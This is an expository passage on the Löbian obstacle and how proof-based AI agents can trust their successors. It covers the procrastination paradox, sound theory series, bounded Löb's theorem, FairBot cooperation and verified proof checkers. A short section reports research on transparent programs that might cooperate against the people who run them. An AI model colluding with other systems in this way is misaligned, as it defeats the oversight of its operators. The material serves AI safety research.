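For a goal like avoiding disaster this does little harm, since any disaster would happen at some definite step. Goals that require making something happen fit less well. Suppose the agent's goal is to press a button three steps away, and its rule requires a proof that it will press the button within κ steps. That statement is false when κ is 0, 1 or 2, so Tκ can't prove it for any plan. The designers could change the limit to κ+3 steps, but for κ = 0 the agent would still have to show that the button is down within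 three steps, without relying on proofs that any successor finds.

It is also unclear what κ represents. It measures nothing in the agent's surroundings, and a rational agent's only reason to believe that such a number exists would be that the logic works if the agent believes it.

### Putting off the button

The Löbian obstacle makes an agent trust its successors too little. Yudkowsky described the opposite problem in *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), and Fallenstein and Soares formalized the paradox the following year.

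An agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, and it doesn't matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent waits if it can prove that the button will go down later, and presses it otherwise. Suppose it also accepts that whatever its later self proves is true. It can then reason as follows:

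1. If it waits now, its later self will either press the button at the next step or wait again.
2. If the later self presses the button, the goal is achieved.
3. If the later self waits, it must have proved that somebody will press the button after that.
4. Whatever the later self proves is true, so somebody will press the button after that.
5. Either way the goal is achieved, so it is fine to wait now.

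The agent therefore waits. Its later self reasons the same way and waits too, as does every version after it, so no version ever presses the button, although each had a proof that some version would.

Only step 4 requires trust, and it requires a lot. The formal version uses the agent with a default action and a suggester. The default is to press the button, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the next version's choice is worth. The next version either takes the default or has a proof that its choice is worth at least as much. If the theory includes its own soundness schema, the agent can therefore prove that waiting is worth at least 1, which is all it needs to approve waiting. Such a theory is inconsistent, but Fallenstein and Soares argue that the problem doesn't come only from the inconsistency. The informal reasoning depends on enough trust in the successor, not on details of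 formal proof. They point out that a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, which Christiano and colleagues designed partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, has almost the same problem.

An agent that reasons in ordinary ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) can't take step 4. It finds no proof that waiting works, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares suggest viewing the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC. An agent that distrusts its own future reasoning has to press the button itself, which is the right action here.

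Herreshoff's agents never press the button, because each Tₙ proves that the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, and so each agent can complete the five steps about its successor. The agent with parametric polymorphism does press it, because to wait, it would need a proof that somebody presses the button within κ steps even if it does nothing now. That claim is false when κ is 0, and Tκ proves only what is true for every κ.

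A comment in the online discussion *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* questions whether there is a problem at all. It argues that the five steps are a recursion without a base case, because each version's conclusion rests on the next version's and the chain never reaches a version that presses the button. If the universe is finite, or if the designers include an order that can't descend forever, some version will eventually press it.

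That diagnosis is right, and the countdown of theories has such a base case. An agent at level seven can wait, and so can its successors at levels six to one, but the agent at level zero has no successor it can trust, so it has to press the button itself. However, if the first agent started at level 10 to the power of 100 and the chain dropped one level every second, the button would be pressed long after the last stars had burned out. In a finite universe, the same reasoning could lead the agents to delay pressing the button until the last possible moment.

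Another way out is to change the goal. "Somebody presses the button at some time" is fully satisfied by a press at any step, however late, and fails only if nobody ever presses it. If each step of delay instead reduces the value by even one percent, waiting can be worth at most 0.99, and a sound theory can't prove that it is worth at least 1, the value of pressing now. The paradox then only affects agents that are completely indifferent to delay. People sometimes want a thing done without caring when, but they usually set a deadline.

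### Why full trust cannot go on forever in a sound theory

Replacing ψ, the condition that brings in ZF, with another condition would not make Herreshoff's series sound. Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. It states that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then the theories have only *nonstandard models*, meaning that they can be true only of number systems with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each theory therefore proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

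The button gives a short proof, provided that a single program can list the axioms of every theory in the series. Say that agent n presses the button if Tₙ does *not* prove "some agent after n presses the button", and waits if it does. (No program could follow this rule exactly, since no search can establish that a proof doesn't exist, but the rule still defines a statement about numbers.)

Tₙ can prove that either agent n+1 presses the button or Tₙ₊₁ proves that some later agent does. Tₙ also proves that the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, so it proves that some agent after n presses the button. This holds for every n, so by the rule every agent waits, and every theory has proved the false statement that a later agent presses the button.

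Agents that reason in sound theories don't have this problem. Such an agent waits only if it has proved that somebody will press the button, and anything proved in a sound theory is true.

According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest patches for the obstacle lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination. An agent may still avoid both failures by trusting its successors about only some statements. One such approach is parametric polymorphism. Another keeps the endless series of theories but limits which theorems of the next theory each one trusts.

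### A sound series, for goals that one failure would refute

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein worked out an endless series of sound theories, which Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, then wrote up. It keeps Herreshoff's condition ψ(n), with ZFC in place of ZF, but asks for less. Each Tₙ is PA plus a single axiom:

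ψ(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

PA can check ψ(n) for any particular n, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for Π₁ statements, which say that something holds for every number, where a finite calculation settles each case. Goldbach's conjecture is one, and so is "at no time t has the AI destroyed the world", as long as a finite calculation can determine the state of the world at time t. If a Π₁ statement is false, it has a counterexample, and PA can refute the statement by checking the counterexample. Every theory in the series includes PA, so if Tₙ₊₁ proved a false Π₁ statement, it would also refute it and be inconsistent. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it also proves that all Π₁ statements provable in Tₙ₊₁ are true. An agent whose goal is a Π₁ statement can therefore approve its successor, which can approve the next, without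 end.

The proof that the theories are consistent again works inside ZFC. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest number n encodes a contradiction in it, so ψ(n) is false and the added axiom of Tₙ adds nothing to PA. That makes Tₙ₋₁ equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent". Tₙ₋₂ adds to PA the consistency of that theory, and after finitely many such steps one reaches T₀. ZFC can prove that all of these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. The rest of the argument is the same as for Herreshoff's series. An inconsistent T₀ would let ZFC prove its own consistency. If any later theory were inconsistent, the one before it would prove both that the later theory is consistent and that it isn't, and would therefore be inconsistent too. Repeating this step would make T₀ inconsistent.

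Once all the theories are consistent, their added axioms are true, so the theories are also sound. This doesn't conflict with the Procrastination Theorem, because Tₙ never proves the full soundness of Tₙ₊₁. The trust doesn't extend to "somebody presses the button at some time", which is not a Π₁ statement because no finite calculation can show that it is false.

Each theory is still weaker than the one before, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't. But the theories don't lose strength in the way those in the countdown do. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which roughly indicates how far into the ordinals the theory can justify reasoning by induction. Fallenstein notes that these ordinals can never increase along the series, and since no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, they stay the same from some point on. He conjectured that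 they are all equal to PA's, but hadn't had time to check. The drawback is that the theories are weak from the start. A true Π₁ axiom doesn't help PA prove Goodstein's theorem, so none of these agents could approve the Goodstein machine that an agent in PA+1 can switch on.

Fallenstein and Soares extended the result to some agents that add up rewards over time. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards are discounted so that the total is finite. The claim that the new policy earns at least as much as the default compares two infinite sums, but they rewrote it as a claim about every pair of times: what the new policy has earned by the first time, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, is at least what the default has earned by the second time. If these quantities are computable fractions, a finite calculation can check each pair, so the claim has the Π₁ form.

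For example, let the steps count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A new policy that earns half a point per step has 0.25 after the first step and can add at most 0.5 even with perfect rewards from then on, so its total can't exceed 0.75. A default that earns 0.9 per step has already collected 0.79 after three steps, which is enough to prove that the new policy is worse. An agent of this kind can therefore trust a successor's proofs that its policies are at least as good as the default. The approach needs discounting, or something else that limits how much the distant future can matter.

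### Harder tests

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a summer workshop at MIRI, lists two designs that pass both of the original tests, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox: parametric polymorphism and a "consistency waterfall", which modifies Herreshoff's series. Nobody was satisfied with either design, but the complaints were vague, so the workshop's participants looked for examples in which the designs would clearly fail.

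In one scenario, an agent that has run out of memory keeps its results in a notebook. It proves a difficult theorem, writes it down, and needs it again a week later. From the notebook entry, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true, so it has to find the proof again. Most of the designs have this problem. Nik Weaver's rule avoids it by allowing an agent to act on a proof that a proof exists.

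In another, an agent faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. The copy acts only on proof, so the agent could save itself the work of finding one by taking the same action. An agent with parametric polymorphism can't do this, because it trusts its copies about later decisions but not about the present one. A reply to the summary argues that this refusal is correct. If the agent imitated whatever it believed its copy would do, an accurate predictor could tell it "you are about to do *a*", for any action *a*, and it would conclude that *a* was safe and do it. The summary's author then added a condition that the copy must have decided without imitating anyone, which supplies the base case that was again missing by ensuring that some agent has checked the action.

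A third test is whether an agent can let itself keep running. An agent with a strict safety rule may be unable to prove that it will be safe in future, but it can easily prove that it will do no harm once it has destroyed itself. Agents in an endless series avoid destroying themselves because they can hand over to a successor in the next theory, but they have to rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code, just to move from Tₙ to Tₙ₊₁. Parametric polymorphism passes this test, since parent and successor share one theory. Yudkowsky objected that it passes only on a technicality, because the agent trusts its later self for being later, so the passing of time takes the place of the rewriting that the other agents have to do.

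The table compares the designs on four properties that one would want together. It assumes that PA, ZF and ZFC are sound.

| Design | Endless line of successors | Somebody presses the button | Proves only true statements | Can leave itself unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard theory, such as ZFC | No | Yes, at once | Yes | No |
| Countdown from level seven | No, seven rewrites at most | Yes, after at most seven delays | Yes | No |
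| Herreshoff's series | Yes | No | No, proves ZF inconsistent | No |
| Fallenstein's sound series | Yes, for Π₁ goals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for goals limited to κ steps | Yes, at once | Yes, for every κ | Yes, but trusts only later decisions |

Polymorphism does best, but an agent that uses it can pursue only goals with a limit of κ steps, and κ has no meaning outside the logic.

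In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares presented the countdown and the sound series as partial solutions, and described a fully satisfying one as an open problem. In their 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, they defended the study of proof-based agents. The usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, breaks the Vingean principle. To work out an action's value, it has to know what its future versions will do in every situation that might follow. Agents that reason about their successors through formal proofs respect the principle, and Fallenstein and Soares considered them the best formal model of such reasoning then available. They thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but offered the work as a possible source of insights for more realistic designs.

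## What happens when the theorem's conditions are weakened

Herreshoff's series and parametric polymorphism keep ordinary arithmetic and ordinary proof. Logicians have also tried weakening the assumptions behind Löb's theorem itself. Its proof assumes an arithmetic strong enough to reason about proofs, a self-referential sentence, the three derivability conditions, and no limit on the length of proofs, and each of these has been weakened in some attempt.

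### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

PA proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product, and a system needs this to reason about proofs. A proof is a text, and in an efficient coding its code number has roughly as many digits as the text has characters. Joining two texts therefore gives a code number about as large as the product of the two original code numbers. For example, 123 followed by 456 is 123,456, which is a little more than 123 × 1,000. Addition isn't enough to produce such numbers, because the sum of two 100-digit numbers has at most 101 digits, and no fixed number of additions doubles the length of every number. So a system that can't prove that products always exist can't prove that any two proofs combine into a longer one, which the distribution steps in Löb's proof require.

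Dan Willard, a logician at the State University of New York at Albany, has published on such systems since 1993. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), he remarks that people could hardly motivate themselves to think without some tentative presumption that their thinking is consistent. His systems include that presumption as an axiom, which amounts to "I am consistent" or, more precisely, "no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this sentence". Adding such an axiom to PA produces an inconsistent theory, because Gödel's second theorem applies to the extended theory.

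Some systems of arithmetic can consistently contain an axiom asserting their own consistency. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) explains that the amount of arithmetic they can keep depends on their rules of proof. Most textbook systems include modus ponens, the rule that infers B from A and "if A, then B". Under such rules, some systems can consistently contain the axiom if they don't prove that every number has a successor. Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others showed that natural systems that do prove this can't prove their own consistency.

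Semantic tableau is a method of proof without modus ponens. To prove φ, one assumes ¬φ and breaks sentences into their parts, branching wherever there are alternatives, until every branch contains some sentence and its negation. The method proves the same theorems, but often needs longer proofs. Under it, some systems can prove that every number has a successor and every two numbers have a sum, and still contain "I am consistent". Most systems that also prove that every two numbers have a product can't contain it. Tableau can already prove every sentence of the form "φ or not φ", so adding these sentences as axioms yields no new theorems. But adding them shortens proofs, and Willard shows that this is enough to make his systems inconsistent.

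An agent that reasoned in one of these systems could still prove a great deal. For every extension of PA, Willard has a self-verifying system that proves counterparts of all the extension's Π₁ theorems. Π₁ statements include claims like "at no time t has the AI destroyed the world". The system can also check any particular product, but it can't prove that every two numbers have a product.

The axiom also gives a parent less than it needs. Suppose a successor has proved Safe(a) and the parent can refute it. With modus ponens, the two proofs combine into a proof of 0 = 1 in a few steps, so a parent that trusts the system's consistency can rule this case out. Tableau proofs can't use modus ponens. A tableau proof of 0 = 1 would still exist, but it might be enormously longer than the two proofs together, and the system can't prove that numbers large enough to code it exist. So the system generally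 can't derive "if Safe(a) is provable, then Safe(a)" from "I am consistent". Including the axiom isn't evidence that the system is consistent, since the same sentence is false when added to PA. The designers have to prove consistency from outside, in a stronger theory.

### Consistency as an endless list of theorems

The logician Sergei Artemov leaves arithmetic unchanged but reinterprets the claim that PA proves its own consistency. By Willard's account, Artemov observed that PA proves an infinite list of theorems, each showing that some part of PA does not prove 0 = 1. The parts grow and together make up all of PA. Any derivation uses only finitely many axioms, so it falls within one of these parts, and in that sense the list covers every derivation.

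The objection is that Artemov replaces the usual consistency statement, a single theorem, with an infinite list of theorems. David Hilbert, whose programme in the 1920s aimed to secure mathematics through consistency proofs, wanted the single theorem. Willard notes that Artemov himself claims only to have "somewhat" achieved Hilbert's goal. The difference matters to an agent because it must approve its successor with a single finite proof, before it knows which axioms the successor will use. One theorem from Artemov's list lets it approve a successor confined to the part of PA that the theorem covers, but it could already approve one confined to PA's first billion axioms.

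### Approving a sentence without calling it true

Löb's theorem stops a system from proving □φ → φ for sentences it can't prove, but it still allows a system to prove that its theorems have some property weaker than truth. Weaver uses *assertibility*, a notion from philosophy. A sentence is assertible if a perfect rational justification for it exists, whether or not that justification is a proof in any particular formal system. He extends PA with a symbol for assertibility, written here as W (for "warranted"), so Wφ means "φ is assertible".

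The axioms for W include these:

- If every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement.
- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is.
- If A and "if A, then B" are both assertible, so is B.
- φ → Wφ, for every φ.

Weaver leaves out the reverse, Wφ → φ, because it would imply that every justified sentence is true, including those whose justification relies on Wφ → φ itself. He also drops the law of excluded middle ("φ or not φ") for sentences that contain W.

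A version of the liar paradox shows why both Wφ → φ and excluded middle must be dropped. Let M be the sentence "M is not assertible". If M holds, then M is assertible by the last axiom, which contradicts M. So M is false. If the system also had Wφ → φ, M could not be assertible, because it would then be true. But "M is not assertible" is M itself, so M would be both true and false. If the system had excluded middle instead, it would prove that a contradiction is assertible. Without either principle, the reasoning stops at "M is false".

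One further axiom states that all the main axioms are assertible. The system can then prove, line by line, that every step in any of its own proofs is assertible. It therefore proves, as a single statement, that everything it proves is assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent.

Weaver adds the rule that whatever an agent may do on a proof of A, it may also do on a proof of WA ("A is assertible"). This handles the two cases that defeated the simpler rule about provability. The agent can go from "either A, or A is provable" to "either WA or WA", which is WA. It can also go from "every instance of A(n) is provable" to "every instance is assertible", and then to "the general statement is assertible".

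Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible, however many W's precede it. Consistent axioms don't guarantee this. PA plus the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction" is consistent, but if the designers start from it, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the acting rule then lets an agent act on 0 = 1.

All this applies only to particular sentences, such as those an assistant reports. A successor that acts for itself is a harder case, because the parent must vouch in advance for every judgement the successor will make. Weaver's simplest solution is to let the successor only prove theorems, which the parent then acts on. He suggests that for an agent that edits its own code, this could mean restricting which parts of the code it may rewrite. Such an agent can improve its reasoning without limit, but it can never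 replace the part that makes the decisions.

If the successor may act, the old difficulty with boxes returns. A parent that learns "the successor's action makes the goal assertible" can conclude only that it is assertible that the goal is assertible, so its rule must accept one more W than the successor's. Weaver therefore leaves the number of W's unspecified. He introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms stating that each is one more than the next. The first agent must prove its goal with κ₁ W's in front, its successor with κ₂, and so on. Natural numbers can satisfy any finite set of these axioms, so the whole collection is consistent. But they can't satisfy all of the axioms at once, because they would have to decrease forever. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard and thinks a standard one is unlikely unless the problem itself changes. His argument also allows every agent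 to do nothing but activate the next one, so it doesn't prevent the procrastination paradox.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Philosophers and game theorists often model reasoners with logics of knowledge. Because nobody can know a falsehood, these logics contain the schema that causes the Löbian obstacle, Kφ → φ ("if the agent knows φ, then φ"), usually as an axiom. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, works out what happens when the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences.

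In the usual logics an agent knows every theorem and everything that follows from what it knows, which gives necessitation and distribution. Internal necessitation becomes *positive introspection*: an agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ. S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, implies this. Löb's theorem then follows, and together with Kφ → φ it makes the agent "know" every sentence. KD45, the standard logic of belief, fails too, although it assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction, not that its beliefs are true. Since this assumption is a theorem, the agent believes that it never believes a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem it then believes a contradiction.

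These logics are consistent as textbooks present them, because their languages cannot form the sentence L. Ahrenbach replies that people can entertain such sentences, and that researchers already add self-reference when they model common knowledge, which can be expressed as "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". But this example doesn't support the argument. S5 remains consistent when common knowledge is added, because the common-knowledge sentence only affirms itself, whereas L puts itself in the "if" part of a conditional. Ahrenbach's conclusion does hold for an agent that does arithmetic, because L can be constructed in arithmetic.

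Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics that keep the principle that knowledge is true (Kφ → φ). They give up positive introspection, so an agent may know something without knowing that it does. People are often in this position, such as when they know the answer to a quiz question but think they are guessing. Ahrenbach also considers giving up Kφ → φ instead, but that would go against the whole history of Western philosophy, and he doesn't attempt the defence it would need.

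A proof-based agent can't make the same choice. If accepting φ means having a proof of φ in T, then T can confirm by calculation that the proof exists, and internal necessitation follows. Avoiding this would require acceptance to depend on something T can't check. Knowledge does, since whether a belief counts as knowledge depends partly on whether it is true. But then the parent has to show that its successor's conclusions are knowledge, and it can learn from the successor's code only how the successor reaches them.

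### A limit on the length of proofs

A real agent has limited time and memory, so it can accept only proofs up to some length. Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k characters". For any particular φ and k, T does prove □ₖφ → φ, because there are only finitely many texts of up to k characters to check. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ and therefore the conditional. If none is, T proves that □ₖφ is false, and the conditional holds trivially.

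This is no use in practice. With an alphabet of 50 characters and a limit of 1,000, the list has about 10 to the power of 1,699 entries. A parent that wants to trust its successor needs a short argument, preferably one that works for any limit. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, showed that such an argument runs into Löb's theorem again. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a statement p(k) about a number k and a limit f(k) that grows with k. The theorem, which appeared in a journal in 2019, is:

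If T proves that for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then there is a number k̂ such that T proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough. If the work of checking a proof inside the system is proportional to the proof's length, any f that grows faster than the logarithm of k is enough. Let p(k) be the statement "action a is safe for an agent with limit k". If a parent could prove, in one argument covering every limit, that a successor's proofs of p(k) are reliable, then T would prove that a is safe for every large enough limit, however destructive a is.

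The proof follows the eleven lines of the original and keeps track of proof lengths. It starts from a sentence ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) is a smaller limit than f(k).

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters. Combining it with the equivalence costs a few extra characters, and confirming inside T that the proof exists costs somewhat more. For large k the total stays below f(k), so p(k) has a proof within f(k) characters.
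2. By the assumption about T, p(k) is true. This establishes "if ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters, then p(k)", which is ψ(k).
3. T has now proved ψ(k) for all large k in one proof of fixed length. To apply it to a particular k, one only has to write k down, which takes about log k digits. For large k the result fits within g(k) characters.
4. So ψ(k) does have a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

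A limit of k characters on proof length could block the theorem only if it were too short to fit this argument, and the argument barely grows as k increases. For example, writing a limit of one million into the argument takes only seven digits.

### Programs that cooperate because of Löb's theorem

Critch wanted the theorem for a constructive purpose. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

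The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither side gains by switching to another program, but adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

FairBot instead searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If its proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit it. But it's unclear what two FairBots do against each other, since each seems to need a proof about the other first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either expected both programs to defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

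The two FairBots cooperate when k is large. Let p(k) be the statement that both cooperate. If p(k) has a proof within k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. T can prove this implication from the code for all k. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, T then proves p(k) for all large k, and the proof is short enough for both programs to find. Mihály Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Yudkowsky had already proved the result for a FairBot with no limit on its search.

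The same reasoning that makes FairBots cooperate prevents a parent from approving its successor. A parent needs □φ → φ for sentences whose truth doesn't depend on whether anyone proves them. FairBot's code makes □φ → φ true for one sentence, because FairBot cooperates when it finds the proof. Critch extended the result to any two programs that each cooperate on finding a proof that the other cooperates, as long as both search far enough, and further when the opponent's code is long. The programs can be written in different languages by different authors.

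Self-fulfilling proofs can also go wrong. In later work with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, Critch described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that this program defects against everyone, although Critch, Dennis and Russell had expected it to cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. A proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, because its "if" part would be false, and finding that proof would make the program defect. Löb's theorem turns this implication into a proof that the program defects.

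Transparent programs might also cooperate against the people who run them. The mathematician Lionel Levine raises this worry in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), and Duclaux and colleagues simulated it with eight simple programs that had only partial information about their opponents. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the required confidence was 0.8, full cooperation appeared abruptly once the information removed 48 percent of the uncertainty about who the opponent was. These programs are far simpler than language models, and the researchers say much work remains before the theory applies to real systems.

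### What the machine-checked proofs changed

Critch's theorem assumed an unspecified proof system that meets certain efficiency conditions. The most demanding is that the system can confirm a proof of length n with another proof whose length is proportional to n. Critch thought this reasonable for practical theorem provers but didn't prove it for a particular system. Duclaux and colleagues fixed one system, PA with two extra constants for "cooperate" and "defect", and checked the whole argument in the proof assistant Lean. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and Lean's small core program verified every step. Anyone relying on the results still has to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

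About 96,000 of those lines concern that one assumption. It has been replaced by a theorem that any proof of length n can be confirmed by a proof whose length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in n. This is much weaker than a proportional bound, but it is enough because Löb's argument only requires confirming proofs whose length grows like a power of log k. The proof that two copies of DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), another name for FairBot, cooperate for all large k therefore no longer needs an unproved efficiency assumption.

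However, "large" may mean very large. Even if the proofs are no longer than the number k written in binary, the sixteenth power of their length is less than k only once k exceeds about 10 to the power of 32. This figure comes from the bound, and the actual threshold may be far lower, but nobody has computed it. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with a table of the smallest limits at which given pairs of programs cooperate.

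Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof in their system into another proof of the same length, so the two must act in opposite ways. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

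Nine of the 78 pairings considered remain undecided, all because one program would have to prove that another's search fails. A program might search for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, so the proof would have established something false, which is impossible in a sound system. The program therefore finds no proof and defects, which makes "it defects" true but unprovable within k characters. An agent with limit k can't always confirm that another agent's search, with the same limit, will fail.

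Without length limits, a proof-based agent can deal with the Löbian obstacle by reasoning in T+1, which proves that T is consistent. With limits, the corresponding step is to allow longer proofs. For any fixed n, the system can prove that it has no contradiction of length n or less, but Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof can't be shorter than some fixed positive power of n. Duclaux and colleagues don't know whether a proof of length about n exists. If one does, a parent could rule out contradictions in its successor's proofs with a limit only slightly larger than the successor's. Each generation would then give up only a few characters of proof length, instead of moving to a weaker theory.

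## How proof checkers and self-changing programs handle their own soundness

People accept Duclaux and colleagues' results without reading the 159,000 lines of Lean behind them, because a small program checked every line. The results are only as good as that program and its axioms. By Gödel's theorem, a checker of this kind can't prove its own logic consistent, so its builders have had to find other reasons to trust it.

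### The kernel

A proof assistant is a large program, and the parts that search for proofs or run shortcuts written by users have bugs. Since the 1970s, many designers have limited the damage from these bugs with a method from an early prover called LCF. Only a small part of the program, the kernel, can create objects of the type "theorem", and all the other code has to call the kernel to apply one of its rules. A bug in the search code can then make the assistant miss a proof but can't produce a false theorem, though a bug in the kernel still can.

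In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison set out to verify the HOL Light kernel, one of the smallest in serious use. The kernel has about 400 lines of code, ten rules of inference and three axioms. Its logic, higher-order logic (HOL), sorts everything into types: truth values, "individuals", and functions from one type to another.

Harrison worried most about the renaming of variables, where earlier HOL systems had gone wrong. For example, the function that takes a truth value x and returns y, whatever x is, gives the same output for true and for false. This is a theorem, and a user may replace y in it with any other term of the same type. If a faulty kernel simply replaced y with x, the function would return its own input, and the kernel would still accept as a theorem that it gives the same output for true and for false. True would then equal false, and every statement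 could be proved. A correct kernel renames the function's own variable first, and the HOL Light code that does this is rather intricate.

### HOL inside HOL

Harrison described the logic and most of the kernel's code inside HOL Light itself and proved two theorems about them:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one added axiom, called I, proves that full HOL is consistent.

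Both proofs build a model, a collection of objects in which every axiom holds. Without the axiom of infinity, the model needs only one individual, and every type is finite. For example, there are two truth values and four functions from truth values to truth values. All of these types fit inside the whole numbers, which full HOL has.

With the axiom of infinity, there must be at least as many individuals as whole numbers. The model also needs all sets of individuals, all sets of those sets, and so on, each level strictly larger than the one before. HOL can't prove that any single type is large enough to hold every level. Axiom I asserts that such a type exists, and ordinary set theory proves that sets of this size exist. HOL with I still can't prove itself consistent.

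Harrison conceded that one could call both results pointless, since neither is the theorem a sceptic wants, but he defended them on practical grounds. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming, and those bugs produce a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof about the weakened system covers them. A bug might still have let HOL Light accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would appear in that proof, and a translation by Steven Obua allowed a differently built prover, Isabelle/HOL, to check HOL Light's proofs. These are good reasons, but they rest on experience and independent checking rather than a proof of soundness.

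The weakened system is no use to a proof-based agent, because a logic whose types are all finite can't do arithmetic. In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) worked out how far one can go before needing a stronger theory. They proved in plain Isabelle/HOL that the logic stays consistent when one adds the sentence "there are at least n individuals" for every n. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these sentences, and some finite model satisfies those. The axiom of infinity is a single sentence, which says that some function on the individuals gives different individuals different outputs and yet misses an individual. It has no finite model, so this method doesn't work for it. They proved its consistency only after adding a universe of sets to Isabelle/HOL.

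### Verified checkers since 2006

Harrison's proof left out the rules that let users define new constants and types, and it described the code only approximately. For example, it didn't account for the fact that text strings in OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in, could be changed after they were created, so a program could alter the statement of a proved theorem.

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *HOL with Definitions*, proved the kernel's rules sound with definitions included. They also produced a version of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language with an exact mathematical description, and proved that it follows the rules. The soundness theorem explicitly assumes a universe that satisfies the axioms of set theory. Kumar (2016) added a verified compiler for CakeML and designed the verified kernel to run on it. The researchers' goal was an unbroken chain of proof from the kernel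 down to machine code. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) points out that verifying HOL in HOL does not permanently settle the question of trust. Even with an unbroken chain of proof, someone still has to accept the set theory, the description of the machine, and the prover that checked the chain.

Lean's position is weaker, although many more people now depend on it. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4 added features to the kernel, partly for speed, which introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro (2024) responded in *Lean4Lean* with a second checker, written in Lean. It checked all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original. Agreement between two checkers is better evidence than the result of one, but the second closely follows the first, and most of the oddities Carneiro found in his own checker were also in the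 original.

A proof that the new checker is correct is much further off. Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory with any finite number of "inaccessible" cardinals (very large infinite sizes) is consistent. That proof doesn't directly cover some of Lean 4's additions. One of its lemmas also turned out to be wrong, so the claim that an expression has essentially only one type is a conjecture again. Consistency can still be proved another way, but a correctness proof for the checker needs some form of the conjecture. In late 2026 Benzmüller and Kirchner wrote that the theory of when Lean treats two expressions as equal by definition was still unsettled. So mathematicians who use Lean rely mostly on its record and the small size of its kernel.

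### A system that replaces itself

These proofs apply to checkers that don't change. An agent that builds successors needs to reason from "φ is provable" to φ, and to let its successor do the same. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) made this possible in the prover HOL4, but with a drawback.

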